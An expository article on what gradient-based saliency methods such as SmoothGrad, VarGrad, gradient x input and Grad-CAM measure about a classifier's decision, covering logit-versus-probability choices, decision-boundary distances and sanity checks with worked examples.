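# What gradient-based explanations measure about a classifier's decision

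## Gradients as explanations, and the theory said to be missing

Gradient-based explanations are methods for judging which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning classifier when it assigned a label. They score each feature of the input, such as a pixel of an image or a measurement on a patient, using a derivative of the classifier's output. The scores take little computation and the methods apply to almost any neural network, but it is harder to say what the scores measure.

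A classifier takes a list of numbers, x = (x1, …, xd), and returns a label. A neural network usually does this in two steps. It first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. People read these numbers as class probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability. The decision function, f, is the real-valued function of x used to choose the label, such as the probability of one class.

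For a function of one variable, the derivative is the slope of its graph. With several variables one can hold all but one of them fixed and take the slope in the one that is left. That slope is the partial derivative, ∂f/∂xᵢ, and the list of all d of them is the gradient, ∇f. Suppose a lender's classifier gives each applicant a score for the class "will repay":

s(x1, x2) = 3·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1,

where x1 is income and x2 is debt, both in units of 10,000 dollars. An applicant with x = (2, 4) scores 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. Raise income by 0.1 and the score goes to 5.3, a change three times as large as the change in income. Raise debt by 0.1 instead and the score falls to 4.95, which is −0.5 times the change in debt. So the gradient is (3, −0.5). Because this score is linear, every other applicant has the same gradient. A neural network's output bends, and its gradient differs from input to input, so an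 explanation built on it concerns one input only.

An attribution is any list of scores, one per feature, meant to express how much each feature matters to an output. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map the same shape as the image, called a saliency map.

### From class probabilities to pictures

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, started from a practical gap. Feature-selection methods ranked the features for a whole dataset at once, and among common classifiers only decision trees gave reasons for a single case. Their remedy was the local gradient. For a two-class problem in which p(x) is the model's probability for the positive class, they defined the explanation vector of an input x0 as

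η(x0) = ∇p(x), evaluated at x = x0.

A small increase in a feature raises the probability if the feature's entry is positive and lowers it if the entry is negative, and they read the entry's absolute value as the amount of influence.

Their most demanding test came from drug discovery. They trained a Gaussian process classifier (a probabilistic model whose gradient has an explicit formula) on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA. They described each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures. They computed the explanation vector for each of 4,512 further compounds and ranked the substructures by their mean gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five that chemists knew to have a detoxifying effect ranked at the bottom, with a mean rank of 138. The gradients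 for individual compounds also revealed an exception that a global ranking would not show. Epoxides generally make a molecule mutagenic, but the epoxide gradient was just below zero for almost all steroids containing one, and toxicologists had described steroids' immunity to this effect in 1983.

This is decent evidence that the model had learned real chemistry and that its gradients could reveal it. But the check used only signs and ranks, so it didn't show what an entry of, for example, 0.02 means. Baehrens and colleagues also noted that the vector is zero wherever the probability is at a maximum, even if one feature clearly decides the class at that point. They suggested looking at second derivatives there.

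Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers. They began with a linear model, in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, and said that the magnitude of each weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear. Near a given image I0, however, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the class score S by a linear function,

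S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I0,

and they carried the reading of the weights over to w. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel, and they kept the largest in absolute value:

M(i, j) = max over channels k of |w(i, j, k)|.

A single run of backpropagation computes the whole map. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the network, as it does in training, but here it computes derivatives with respect to the pixels rather than the weights.

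Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels where the smallest changes would move the score the most to lie on the object. To test this, they turned the maps into bounding boxes for the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a contest on a large collection of labelled photographs. Their boxes had a top-5 error of 46.4%, a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels. The winning method, which had also learned from object positions, had an error of 29.9%.

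### Four variants and the faults they were to mend

The maps were also messy, with many bright pixels scattered in places that looked random. Most later variants began as attempts to clean up the maps.

Gradient × input multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its feature:

aᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x).

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, reported that this simple step improved saliency maps substantially. They read the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. For the loan applicant, the scores are 3·2 = 6 and −0.5·4 = −2. They add up to 4, which is the applicant's score of 5 minus the score of 1 at zero income and zero debt. The match is exact because the function is linear; for a network it is an approximation, and possibly a poor one. According to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards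 better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, the step was originally meant to sharpen the maps. Some of that sharpness may come from the photograph and not from the network, since an edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. A pixel with the value zero also always gets a score of zero, so if black is coded as 0, the map of a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball.

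Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, went after the noise directly. Their conjecture was that the derivative of a class score fluctuates sharply over tiny distances, so that the gradient at one exact point is partly an accident. They took an image, moved it gradually towards a copy that looked identical to a person, and tracked the partial derivatives for one pixel. The network classified every image on the way correctly, and yet the derivatives changed a great deal. So they averaged. SmoothGrad is the mean gradient over n noisy copies of the input,

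SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ),

where each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They found that σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that more than about 50 copies added little. They made these choices by eye, because no ground truth existed against which to score a map. They were also open about the alternative, namely that the scattered pixels are a faithful record of what the network does, in which case smoothing would remove something true.

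SmoothGrad-squared squares each partial derivative before averaging:

SG²ᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ [∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ)]².

Squaring removes the gradient's sign. The sign is awkward in photographs because a dark ball on a bright background can have negative gradients where a white ball on a dark one has positive gradients, though the network recognises a ball in both. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as an unpublished variant, absent from the SmoothGrad paper but the default setting in the public code. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the same name for the square of the average, which differs from the average of the squares whenever the derivative varies under the noise.

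VarGrad keeps the noisy copies and takes the variance of the partial derivative over them:

VGᵢ(x) = variance over k of ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ).

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced VarGrad as the variance counterpart of SmoothGrad in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, and thanked Jaime Smith for the idea. They did not identify a separate problem that it was meant to fix.

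On the loan applicant the five formulas give the following scores.

| Score | Income (x1 = 2) | Debt (x2 = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | −2 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | −0.5 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 9 | 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are not a slip. The slope of a linear function is the same at every noisy copy, so its variance is zero, however strongly the function depends on the feature. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) gave the general version of this point, using Taylor's theorem to show that VarGrad, in its approximate form, is independent of the gradient. One can see why from the first step of the expansion. Near x,

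∂f/∂xᵢ(x + ε) ≈ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) + Σⱼ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) · εⱼ.

The first term is constant, so it adds nothing to the variance. The variance is σ² times the sum of the squared second derivatives, a measure of how much the function bends.

SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad nevertheless often produce similar maps. A mean square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so with the same noisy copies, SmoothGrad-squared equals the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad. If a pixel's derivative is +4 on half of the noisy copies and −4 on the other half, SmoothGrad scores it 0, while SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad both score it 16. The same pixel can therefore be the least or the most important in an image, depending on whether one squares before averaging. Hooker and colleagues observed that real images are often close to this example, with a mean gradient much smaller than the mean squared gradient.

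### The complaint of 2022

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022) reviewed these methods in *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*. They granted that the methods are intuitive and the visualisations good, but concluded that there is "no theoretical framework that explains how they quantify the impact" of features on the decision function, by which they meant the probability that the network gives to a class.

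The partial derivative and each of its variants have exact definitions, but Gat and colleagues found no account of the quantity behind the score. We can call this the target quantity, a number with a meaning of its own, defined independently of the method, that the score should equal, estimate or bound. A pollster's sample average, for example, estimates the average of the whole population, so a statistician can say how far off the poll is likely to be. If a saliency map has no target, nobody can say whether a pixel with a score of 6 had twice the impact of a pixel with a score of 3. We can say that SmoothGrad's pictures look cleaner than the raw gradient's, but not that they are more accurate.

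Gat and colleagues reported the intuition that a feature's impact is its partial derivative, because the gradient represents how far perturbations of each feature would change the function's value. But a perturbation has a size and a direction, and other features may change with it. The partial derivative assumes a vanishingly small step in one feature alone, and the intuition doesn't justify that choice. The rationales for gradient × input are just as loose. Shrikumar and colleagues took it as an estimate of the effect of zeroing the input, Ancona and colleagues traced it to a wish for sharper maps, and Gat and colleagues presented it as a way of dealing with correlated features.

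Others had raised parts of this concern. Ancona and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the results of backpropagation-based methods can hardly be related directly to changes in the output. Hooker and colleagues found "limited theoretical understanding" of what the noise-averaging methods do. Smilkov and colleagues asked for theoretical arguments for or against their own conjecture about fluctuating derivatives.

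The claim that there was "no theoretical framework" was too strong if taken literally. The Taylor analysis of SmoothGrad and VarGrad was four years old by then, and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path between two inputs, came with a proof about what its scores sum to. However, the Taylor analysis rewrites the scores in terms of higher derivatives and gives no reason to define impact by those derivatives. The complaint is therefore more defensible if it is about what the scores mean rather than how much mathematics existed.

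Papers continued to describe a theory of gradient-based explanations as missing after 2022. Gat and colleagues had offered a framework that year, built on a quantity called functional entropy. But in 2024, *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* still sought to construct a theory of why adding noise to the input reduces noise in the map. The same year, Wang, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the definition of importance "lacks rigorous mathematical support". They added that the problem is hard because an input with d features needs d scores, and there is only one prediction to determine them.

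Anyone who wants to supply the missing quantity must first decide which output it concerns. Baehrens and colleagues differentiated a probability, while Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the unnormalised class score. The change of input must also be specified. The raw gradient concerns an infinitesimal step, gradient × input a jump to zero, and SmoothGrad a set of noisy copies whose spread someone chose by looking at the pictures. The score might equal the quantity, estimate it with some error, bound it from above, or only rank the features in the same order. The definition also depends on its purpose. A chemist deciding which substructure to remove from a compound and an engineer checking whether a network responds to the animal or the background are asking about impact in different senses, and one number may not serve both.

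## Which output of the classifier is differentiated

At least six things could count as the decision of a classifier with a softmax: the label, the logit of one class, the difference between two logits, the probability of a class, the logarithm of that probability, and the distance from the input to the nearest point where the label changes. People mix them up. Wang and Wang pointed out in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022) that classifiers written in the software library PyTorch usually omit the softmax step. Popular tools therefore often apply integrated gradients to a logit, although its inventors proposed it for the probability. This matters because the candidates can rank the features in completely different orders.

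### The label, the logits and the probabilities

The gradient of the label is useless for explaining a decision, even though the label is the most natural reading of "decision". Suppose the lender labels an applicant "will repay" whenever the score 3·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 is above zero. The applicant with income 2 and debt 4 scores 5. Changing the income or debt by 0.1 or less does not change the label, so both partial derivatives of the label are zero. The same is true for every applicant whose score is not zero. Where the score is zero, the label jumps and has no gradient. Those points form a line in the plane of incomes and debts, and a line has no area, so the label's gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient method therefore has to differentiate a smoother quantity that determines the label.

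Write fᵢ for the logit of class i and pᵢ for its probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log pᵢ = fᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The gradient of the last term is Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)·∇fⱼ divided by Σₖ exp(fₖ). Each exp(fⱼ) divided by the total is pⱼ, so

∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ·∇fⱼ.

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Multiplying by pᵢ therefore gives the gradient of the probability:

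∇pᵢ = pᵢ · (∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ·∇fⱼ).

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) contains the same formula, with derivatives taken at a layer inside the network. The sum on the right is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by each class's probability. A feature scores highly if it raises logit i by more than it raises the logits of the other classes with substantial probability.

The formula also implies that the gradients of the probability and its logarithm differ only by the positive factor pᵢ, so they rank the features identically at any one input. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, tried both with Grad-CAM, a method that weights the feature maps of a late layer by their averaged gradients, and could barely see a difference in their example. They did see a difference with RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that combines gradients from a series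 of inputs. This is expected because pᵢ changes along the series, so it scales the gradients by different amounts.

With two classes the formula simplifies to

∇p₁ = p₁·(1 − p₁)·(∇f₁ − ∇f₂),

so the probability and the logit difference also rank the features alike at a point. Give the lender's other class a logit of 0. The applicant's probability of repaying is then 0.993, and its gradient is about (0.020, −0.0033). The logit difference has the gradient (3, −0.5). Income outweighs debt six to one in both. The agreement does not extend to comparisons between applicants, since p₁·(1 − p₁) is 0.25 for an undecided case and almost nothing for a certain one.

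With three classes even the ranking at a single input can depend on the output. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and cars using two features, the amount of fur and the pointedness of the ears, with the logits

cat: 3·fur + 2·ears, dog: 3·fur, car: 0.

At fur = 0.46 and ears = 0.11 the probabilities are about 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The gradients of the candidates are as follows.

| Output | Fur | Ears |
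|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 |
| Cat logit | 3 | 2 |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | 0 | 2 |
| Cat logit minus car logit | 3 | 2 |
| Probability of cat | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Log probability of cat | 0.3 | 1 |

The gradient of the cat logit is larger for fur than for ears, but the gradient of the cat probability is more than three times as large for ears as for fur. This is because fur raises the dog logit just as much as the cat logit, and dog is the only other class with a substantial probability.

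Wang and Wang reached the probability gradient by a different argument. They argued that people who ask why an image is a cat usually mean "why a cat and not something else". They therefore proposed subtracting from each class's explanation a weighted average of the explanations for the other classes. The weights are the softmax probabilities computed without the target class, here 0.8 for the dog and 0.2 for the car. The result is (3, 2) − 0.8·(3, 0) = (0.6, 2), which is proportional to the probability gradient. They proved that this proportionality always holds for gradient methods.

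### Adding one function to every logit

The disagreement between logits and probabilities might look like a difference of emphasis. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, gave a short argument that it goes deeper. Take any differentiable function g(x) and add it to every logit of a network. The exponential of each logit is then multiplied by exp(g(x)), and so is the sum of the exponentials. The factor cancels:

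exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Adding the same differentiable function g(x) to every logit leaves all probabilities, predicted labels and logit differences unchanged, along with the training loss. But it changes the gradient of each logit from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and because g is arbitrary, the new gradient at a given input can be any vector.

A two-class network with logits 2·x1 and 0 has probabilities that depend only on x1, and the gradient of its first logit is (2, 0). Adding 10·x2 to both logits changes that gradient to (2, 10). A saliency map of the first logit would then show x2 as five times as important as x1, although changing x2 cannot affect any probability. The gradient of the logit difference is still (2, 0), and the gradient of the first probability is still p₁·(1 − p₁)·(2, 0). Adding −2·x1 to both original logits instead makes the first logit constant,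 so its gradient is (0, 0) even though the classifier still uses x1 as before.

Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own" and advised practitioners to avoid explanations based on them.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, carried out the manipulation on VGG19, a convolutional image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The last pooling layer of VGG19 outputs a coarse grid of activations in many channels. Lerma and Lucas summed the activations in the upper left corner of the grid across all channels, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. They did not retrain the network or change any image. They then ran Grad-CAM on the original and altered networks.

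On a photograph with a football, the original network's map highlighted the ball. The altered network's map, computed from the logit, highlighted the upper left corner instead. The same thing happened for the class "maze", for which the original map had followed the lines painted on the grass, and for a photograph of a dog. The maps computed from the probabilities did not change. The algebra guarantees that the alteration leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the argument does not depend on the number of pictures. The pictures show that a widely used method fails visibly under a simple modification.

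Further training would not undo the change to the network. The loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero. Lerma and Lucas noted that anyone with access to a repository of models could make such a change to undermine confidence in a model, and that users would find the change hard to notice.

### Networks that nobody has tampered with

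One objection is that nobody would add a term that depends on the corner of the image to all the logits of a network they meant to use. The logit gradients of ordinary trained networks look structured and are often concentrated on the object. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves set out to explain this structure through a model of the data implicit in the logits.

A result in Lerma and Lucas's first paper strengthens the usual reply. The gradient of the standard training loss with respect to the logit of class c is p_c − t_c, where t_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. These terms sum to zero over all classes, so in plain gradient descent the updates to the last layer's weights also sum to zero over the classes. Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so gradually removes any component that the classes' weights shared at the start.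 The logits of such a network should therefore add up to nearly the same number at every input, which makes a large hidden g unlikely.

So training does tend to pick one of the infinitely many versions of the logits that give the same probabilities, but by a convention that has little to do with the decision. If the logits sum to a constant, the gradient of one logit measures how it changes relative to the unweighted average of all the logits, in which a class with no chance of winning counts as much as the runner-up. Suppose the cat classifier had 997 more classes like the car, with the car's 10% shared among them all. The average of the logit gradients would be almost zero, and fur would still rank first in the gradient of the cat logit, while ears would still rank first in the gradient of the cat probability.

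Experiments on unaltered networks support this. Wang and Wang tested nine pretrained image networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, nudging every pixel slightly up or down according to the sign of its score. Following the logit gradient raised the logit, but the probability and the accuracy did not rise to match. Following the weighted contrast raised both. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found the same pattern with their own code, after learning from Wang and Wang that the limit on the pixel changes had been 0.003, not the published 0.001. The logit result is the more informative one, because it shows that raising the logit was an unreliable way to raise the probability. The weighted contrast follows the gradient of the probability, so it was expected to raise the probability.

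In a second, less circular test, Wang and Wang trained a network on 200 bird species and chose photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They blurred every region that Grad-CAM did not score as positive for that species. If the map is right, blurring should increase that species' share of the top two species' combined probability. The share averaged 0.290 before blurring and rose to 0.406 with maps computed from the logit and 0.776 with maps computed from the probability. Eriksson and colleagues found that it rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with logit maps and 0.759 with probability maps. In one photograph, the network gave the black-footed albatross a probability of 0.221 and the northern fulmar 0.731. Blurring the regions that the logit map marked as evidence against the albatross reduced the albatross's probability to below 0.05, because the map had treated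 most of the bird as evidence for both species. With the contrastive map, the albatross's probability rose to 0.835.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, compared logit and probability maps on an image of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The logit map for the cat also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not. However, the gradient of the probability can nearly vanish when the network is very confident. On a picture of an axolotl, which the network recognised with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, this gradient was so close to zero that the probability map missed the animal, while the logit map found it. Cai therefore proposed differentiating the sum of the logit and the log probability. The resulting map finds the axolotl, but adding g to every logit also adds g to the sum, which brings back the ambiguity that using the probability had removed. Lerma and Lucas preferred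 probabilities in general but allowed logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients. Wang and Wang found that logit maps locate objects better and probability maps separate classes better, so they thought the choice should depend on the purpose.

The shift argument shows that two classifiers can agree on every probability for every possible input and still have different logit gradients. Those gradients therefore depend partly on how the network represents its behaviour, which may be what someone studying its internals wants. The argument does not show that the logit map of any particular trained network is wrong. But a single logit is the wrong quantity to differentiate when measuring how much a feature affects the decision, even if its maps usually look sensible. Logit differences, probabilities and log probabilities are all suitable in this respect, because their gradients are the same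 for any two classifiers that agree on every probability.

### The distance to the boundary

The remaining candidate concerns how far the input would have to move before the label changed. For two classes, let f be the difference between the logits, so that the decision boundary is the set of inputs where f = 0. With more classes, f is the winning logit minus a rival's, often called the margin.

To estimate the distance, replace f near x by its first-order approximation, f(x) + ∇f(x)·r, where r is the change in the input. Then look for the shortest r that brings this to zero. The approximation changes fastest along the gradient, so the shortest r lies along the gradient too:

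r = −f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖², with length |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

Here ‖∇f‖ is the norm of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the loan applicant, r is about (−1.62, 0.27), and its length is 5 divided by 3.04, or 1.64. The smallest change that leads to a refusal is to lose 16,200 dollars of income and take on 2,700 dollars of debt. Which change is smallest depends on the units. If the lender recorded debt in single dollars, the same formula would give a different change.

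The estimate is exact when f is linear apart from a constant, as it is here. *DeepFool* (2015) starts from this case and introduces a method for finding small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. For a curved f, the method takes the estimated step, computes a new linear approximation at the point it reaches, and repeats until the label changes. For several classes, the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes computing the distance to the boundary with each other class and taking the smallest. The estimate is also exact for a piecewise linear network if the nearest boundary point lies in the same piece as the input.

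The choice of output matters here even with two classes. The applicant's probability of repaying reaches 0.5 at the same boundary, so one could also apply the formula to p₁ − 0.5. The formula then gives 24.4 instead of 1.64. The gradient points in the same direction, but the probability curve is so flat at 0.993 that its tangent line reaches 0.5 far past the boundary.

A small ripple can spoil the estimate too. Suppose the logit difference is

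f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2).

The sine term never exceeds 0.01, so the boundary stays within 0.005 of the line x1 = 0, and the point (1, 0) is about 1 away from it. But the gradient at that point is (2, 10), so the formula gives 2 divided by 10.2, or 0.196, which is too small by a factor of five. The gradient also points mainly along x2, which can hardly change the output. The shifted logit had the same gradient, but here it belongs to the decision function itself, so switching from logits to probabilities will not remove it.

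The distance from an input to the decision boundary is a single number, but an attribution requires a number for each feature. The natural source for these is the direction of the shortest path to the boundary. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) built two attribution methods on this idea in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. They argued that the only faithful explanation of a linear classifier is the normal vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary. In a piecewise linear network, the gradient at the input may be normal only to the extension of some boundary segment into a region where no boundary exists. Their boundary-based saliency map therefore takes the gradient at the nearest boundary point instead. A second method, boundary-based integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line between the input and that point to include more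 than one segment.

Wang and colleagues also proved a bound on how much the gradient can differ between the input and the boundary point. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance in a ball around the input that reaches the boundary, then the gradients at the two points differ by at most λ times the distance between them. This is close to restating the assumption, but it identifies the right condition. For the rippled function, λ is 10,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful. On ImageNet, they measured a gap of 8.48 between the two gradients for a standard network, and between 0.41 and 2.25 for networks trained to resist small adversarial changes. Such networks may also have smaller gradients overall, which could account for part of the drop.

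This definition is flawed because Wang and colleagues differentiate the logit of the predicted class, and the gradient of a single logit is generally not normal to the boundary. In the shifted example, the boundary is the line x1 = 0, with normal (1, 0), but the gradient of the first logit is (2, 10) everywhere. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) gives the correct definition, which uses the gradient of the difference between two logits. The boundary is where this difference is zero, so the gradient is normal to it. The shift argument no longer applies with this correction.

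Finding the exact nearest point on the boundary is NP-hard for piecewise linear networks, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so Wang and colleagues ran several adversarial attacks and kept the closest label change they found. *MFABA* (2023) argues that the straight path used by Wang and colleagues limits performance, and proposes an attribution based on a second-order expansion of the loss. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) builds scores from an approximation to the boundary near the input. In a test on images, these scores indicated the nearest boundary about as well as LIME, an older method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around the input.

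Even an exact explanation based on the nearest boundary compares the predicted class with only one other class. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) poses the question as "Why P, rather than Q?", which requires choosing Q. The cat photograph is 0.11 from the boundary with dogs and 0.44 from the boundary with cars, so using the nearest boundary gives all the credit to the ears and none to the fur. This correctly explains why the photograph is classified as a cat rather than a dog. The boundary with cars has the normal (3, 2), so the fur gets more credit than the ears when the alternative is a car.

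## Why convincing saliency maps are not evidence of a correct measure

Researchers have often chosen between saliency methods by looking at the maps they produce. If a network labels a photograph "junco" and the map highlights the bird, the map seems to show what the network used, because a person would also have looked at the bird.

This reasoning depends on three assumptions: that the map could have highlighted the bird only because of something the network had learned, that the network recognises juncos by the bird and not by the branch underneath, and that a bright pixel contributed more to the decision than a dim one.

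If the network relied on the branch, a correct map would highlight the branch and look wrong, while an incorrect map could highlight the bird and look right. The map can therefore confirm the method only for someone who already knows what the network relies on. No experiment is needed to see this problem, but the other two assumptions can be tested.

### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

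An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a neural network or training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares its output with several saliency maps and finds them strikingly similar. The paper then introduces two checks of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

The first check replaces the learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues did this to Inception v3, an image classifier with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9% on ImageNet, in 17 steps from the output down to the input. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time, and repeated the check on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Their similarity measures included the rank correlation of the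 pixel scores and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. Comparing a gradient map with pure noise gave a score within 0.002 of zero on every measure.

The second check breaks the link between images and labels by shuffling the training labels of the two small datasets and training networks until they reproduce more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. If its maps match those of a properly trained network, the maps cannot explain how either network connects a digit's shape to its label.

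| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Map changes, but most of the digit still scores positive |

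Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. A later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), likewise counted only two methods that fully passed. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray from a contest to predict children's ages from their bones. The map from a trained network looked almost identical to the map from a network with completely random weights.

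The results for gradient × input are mixed because the image's own edges and zeros carry over into the product. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied fixed images by random vectors instead of the gradient, the structure of the image still dominated the product. The random vector determines the signs, so the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, though the outline of the bird remained visible long after that.

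Even the plain gradient can show edges without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network that slides a single 3×3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions that cover it gave a positive result. These are the same positions throughout a uniform area but different ones at an edge, so the edges show up in the map.

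### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation changes how derivatives travel back through a ReLU, a unit that passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one. Ordinary backpropagation passes on the derivative from the layer above if the unit's input is positive, and stops it otherwise. Guided backpropagation also requires the derivative itself to be positive. The result is no longer the derivative of the network's output, but the pictures are much cleaner.

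Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple untrained network the result is approximately the input image itself. Their network has one convolutional layer with N filters, followed by ReLUs and an output layer. Every weight is an independent random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Take one patch of the image, written as a vector y. Filter wᵢ responds to the patch if wᵢ·y is positive, and a weight vᵢ connects that response to the class logit. Guided backpropagation then returns, for this patch,

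Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ·y > 0.

With many filters, the sum is close to N times its expected term. The two factors are independent, so their expectations multiply. The average of max(v, 0) is c/√(2π). A random filter that responds to the patch points, on average, in the direction of the patch, and counting the silent filters as zero gives an average of c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖. The expected term is therefore

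(c²/2π) · y/‖y‖,

which is the patch itself, rescaled. If all patches have roughly the same norm, putting them back in their places reproduces the image. The class has dropped out of the formula, so the map is the same for every class.

The plain gradient uses v instead of max(v, 0). Since v is negative as often as it is positive, its average is zero and the copies of the patch cancel. Nie and colleagues showed that the map then approaches random noise, which is reasonable for a network with random weights.

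The recovery works because each filter covers only a small patch. By one estimate, bringing the error below 0.1 takes at most thousands of filters if each covers 3×3 pixels in three colours. A network without local filters performed worse with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Nie and colleagues had only an approximate argument for trained networks, which they supported with experiments on the classifier VGG-16. Trained convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and the guided map shows what remains. This helps explain why the map looks so much like attention to the object. When they loaded the trained convolutional layers but left the later layers random, the guided map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby.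 The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided map hardly changed.

### Disputes over the checks

Later work has qualified the 2018 verdicts in several ways. Yona and Greenfeld objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of images could decide the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network's map may well highlight the digit, as should a correct map for a trained network. Similarity between the two maps therefore need not count against the method.

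Saliency maps can be tested on tasks in which the correct map differs from the obvious one. In one such task, each digit image had a rectangle, a circle or nothing added to it. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with an accuracy of 0.99. In another task, two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, appeared side by side, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave different maps for a random network than for a trained one.

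Like earlier researchers, Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, but they knew what the maps should show. Their finding is compatible with Nie and colleagues' because training on a different task changes which patches the convolutional layers let through. Guided maps can therefore differ between two networks even if they barely differ between two classes in the same network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the checks from the other side, arguing that passing them proves little. SSIM contains the factor

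(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that printed fresh noise each time would pass with an excellent score. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

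Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising only the upper layers should leave some of a correct map intact. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, the output can't depend on it, whether the upper layers are trained or random, so its score should be near zero both before and after. They found that in networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, the logits stayed correlated with the originals after one layer was randomised.

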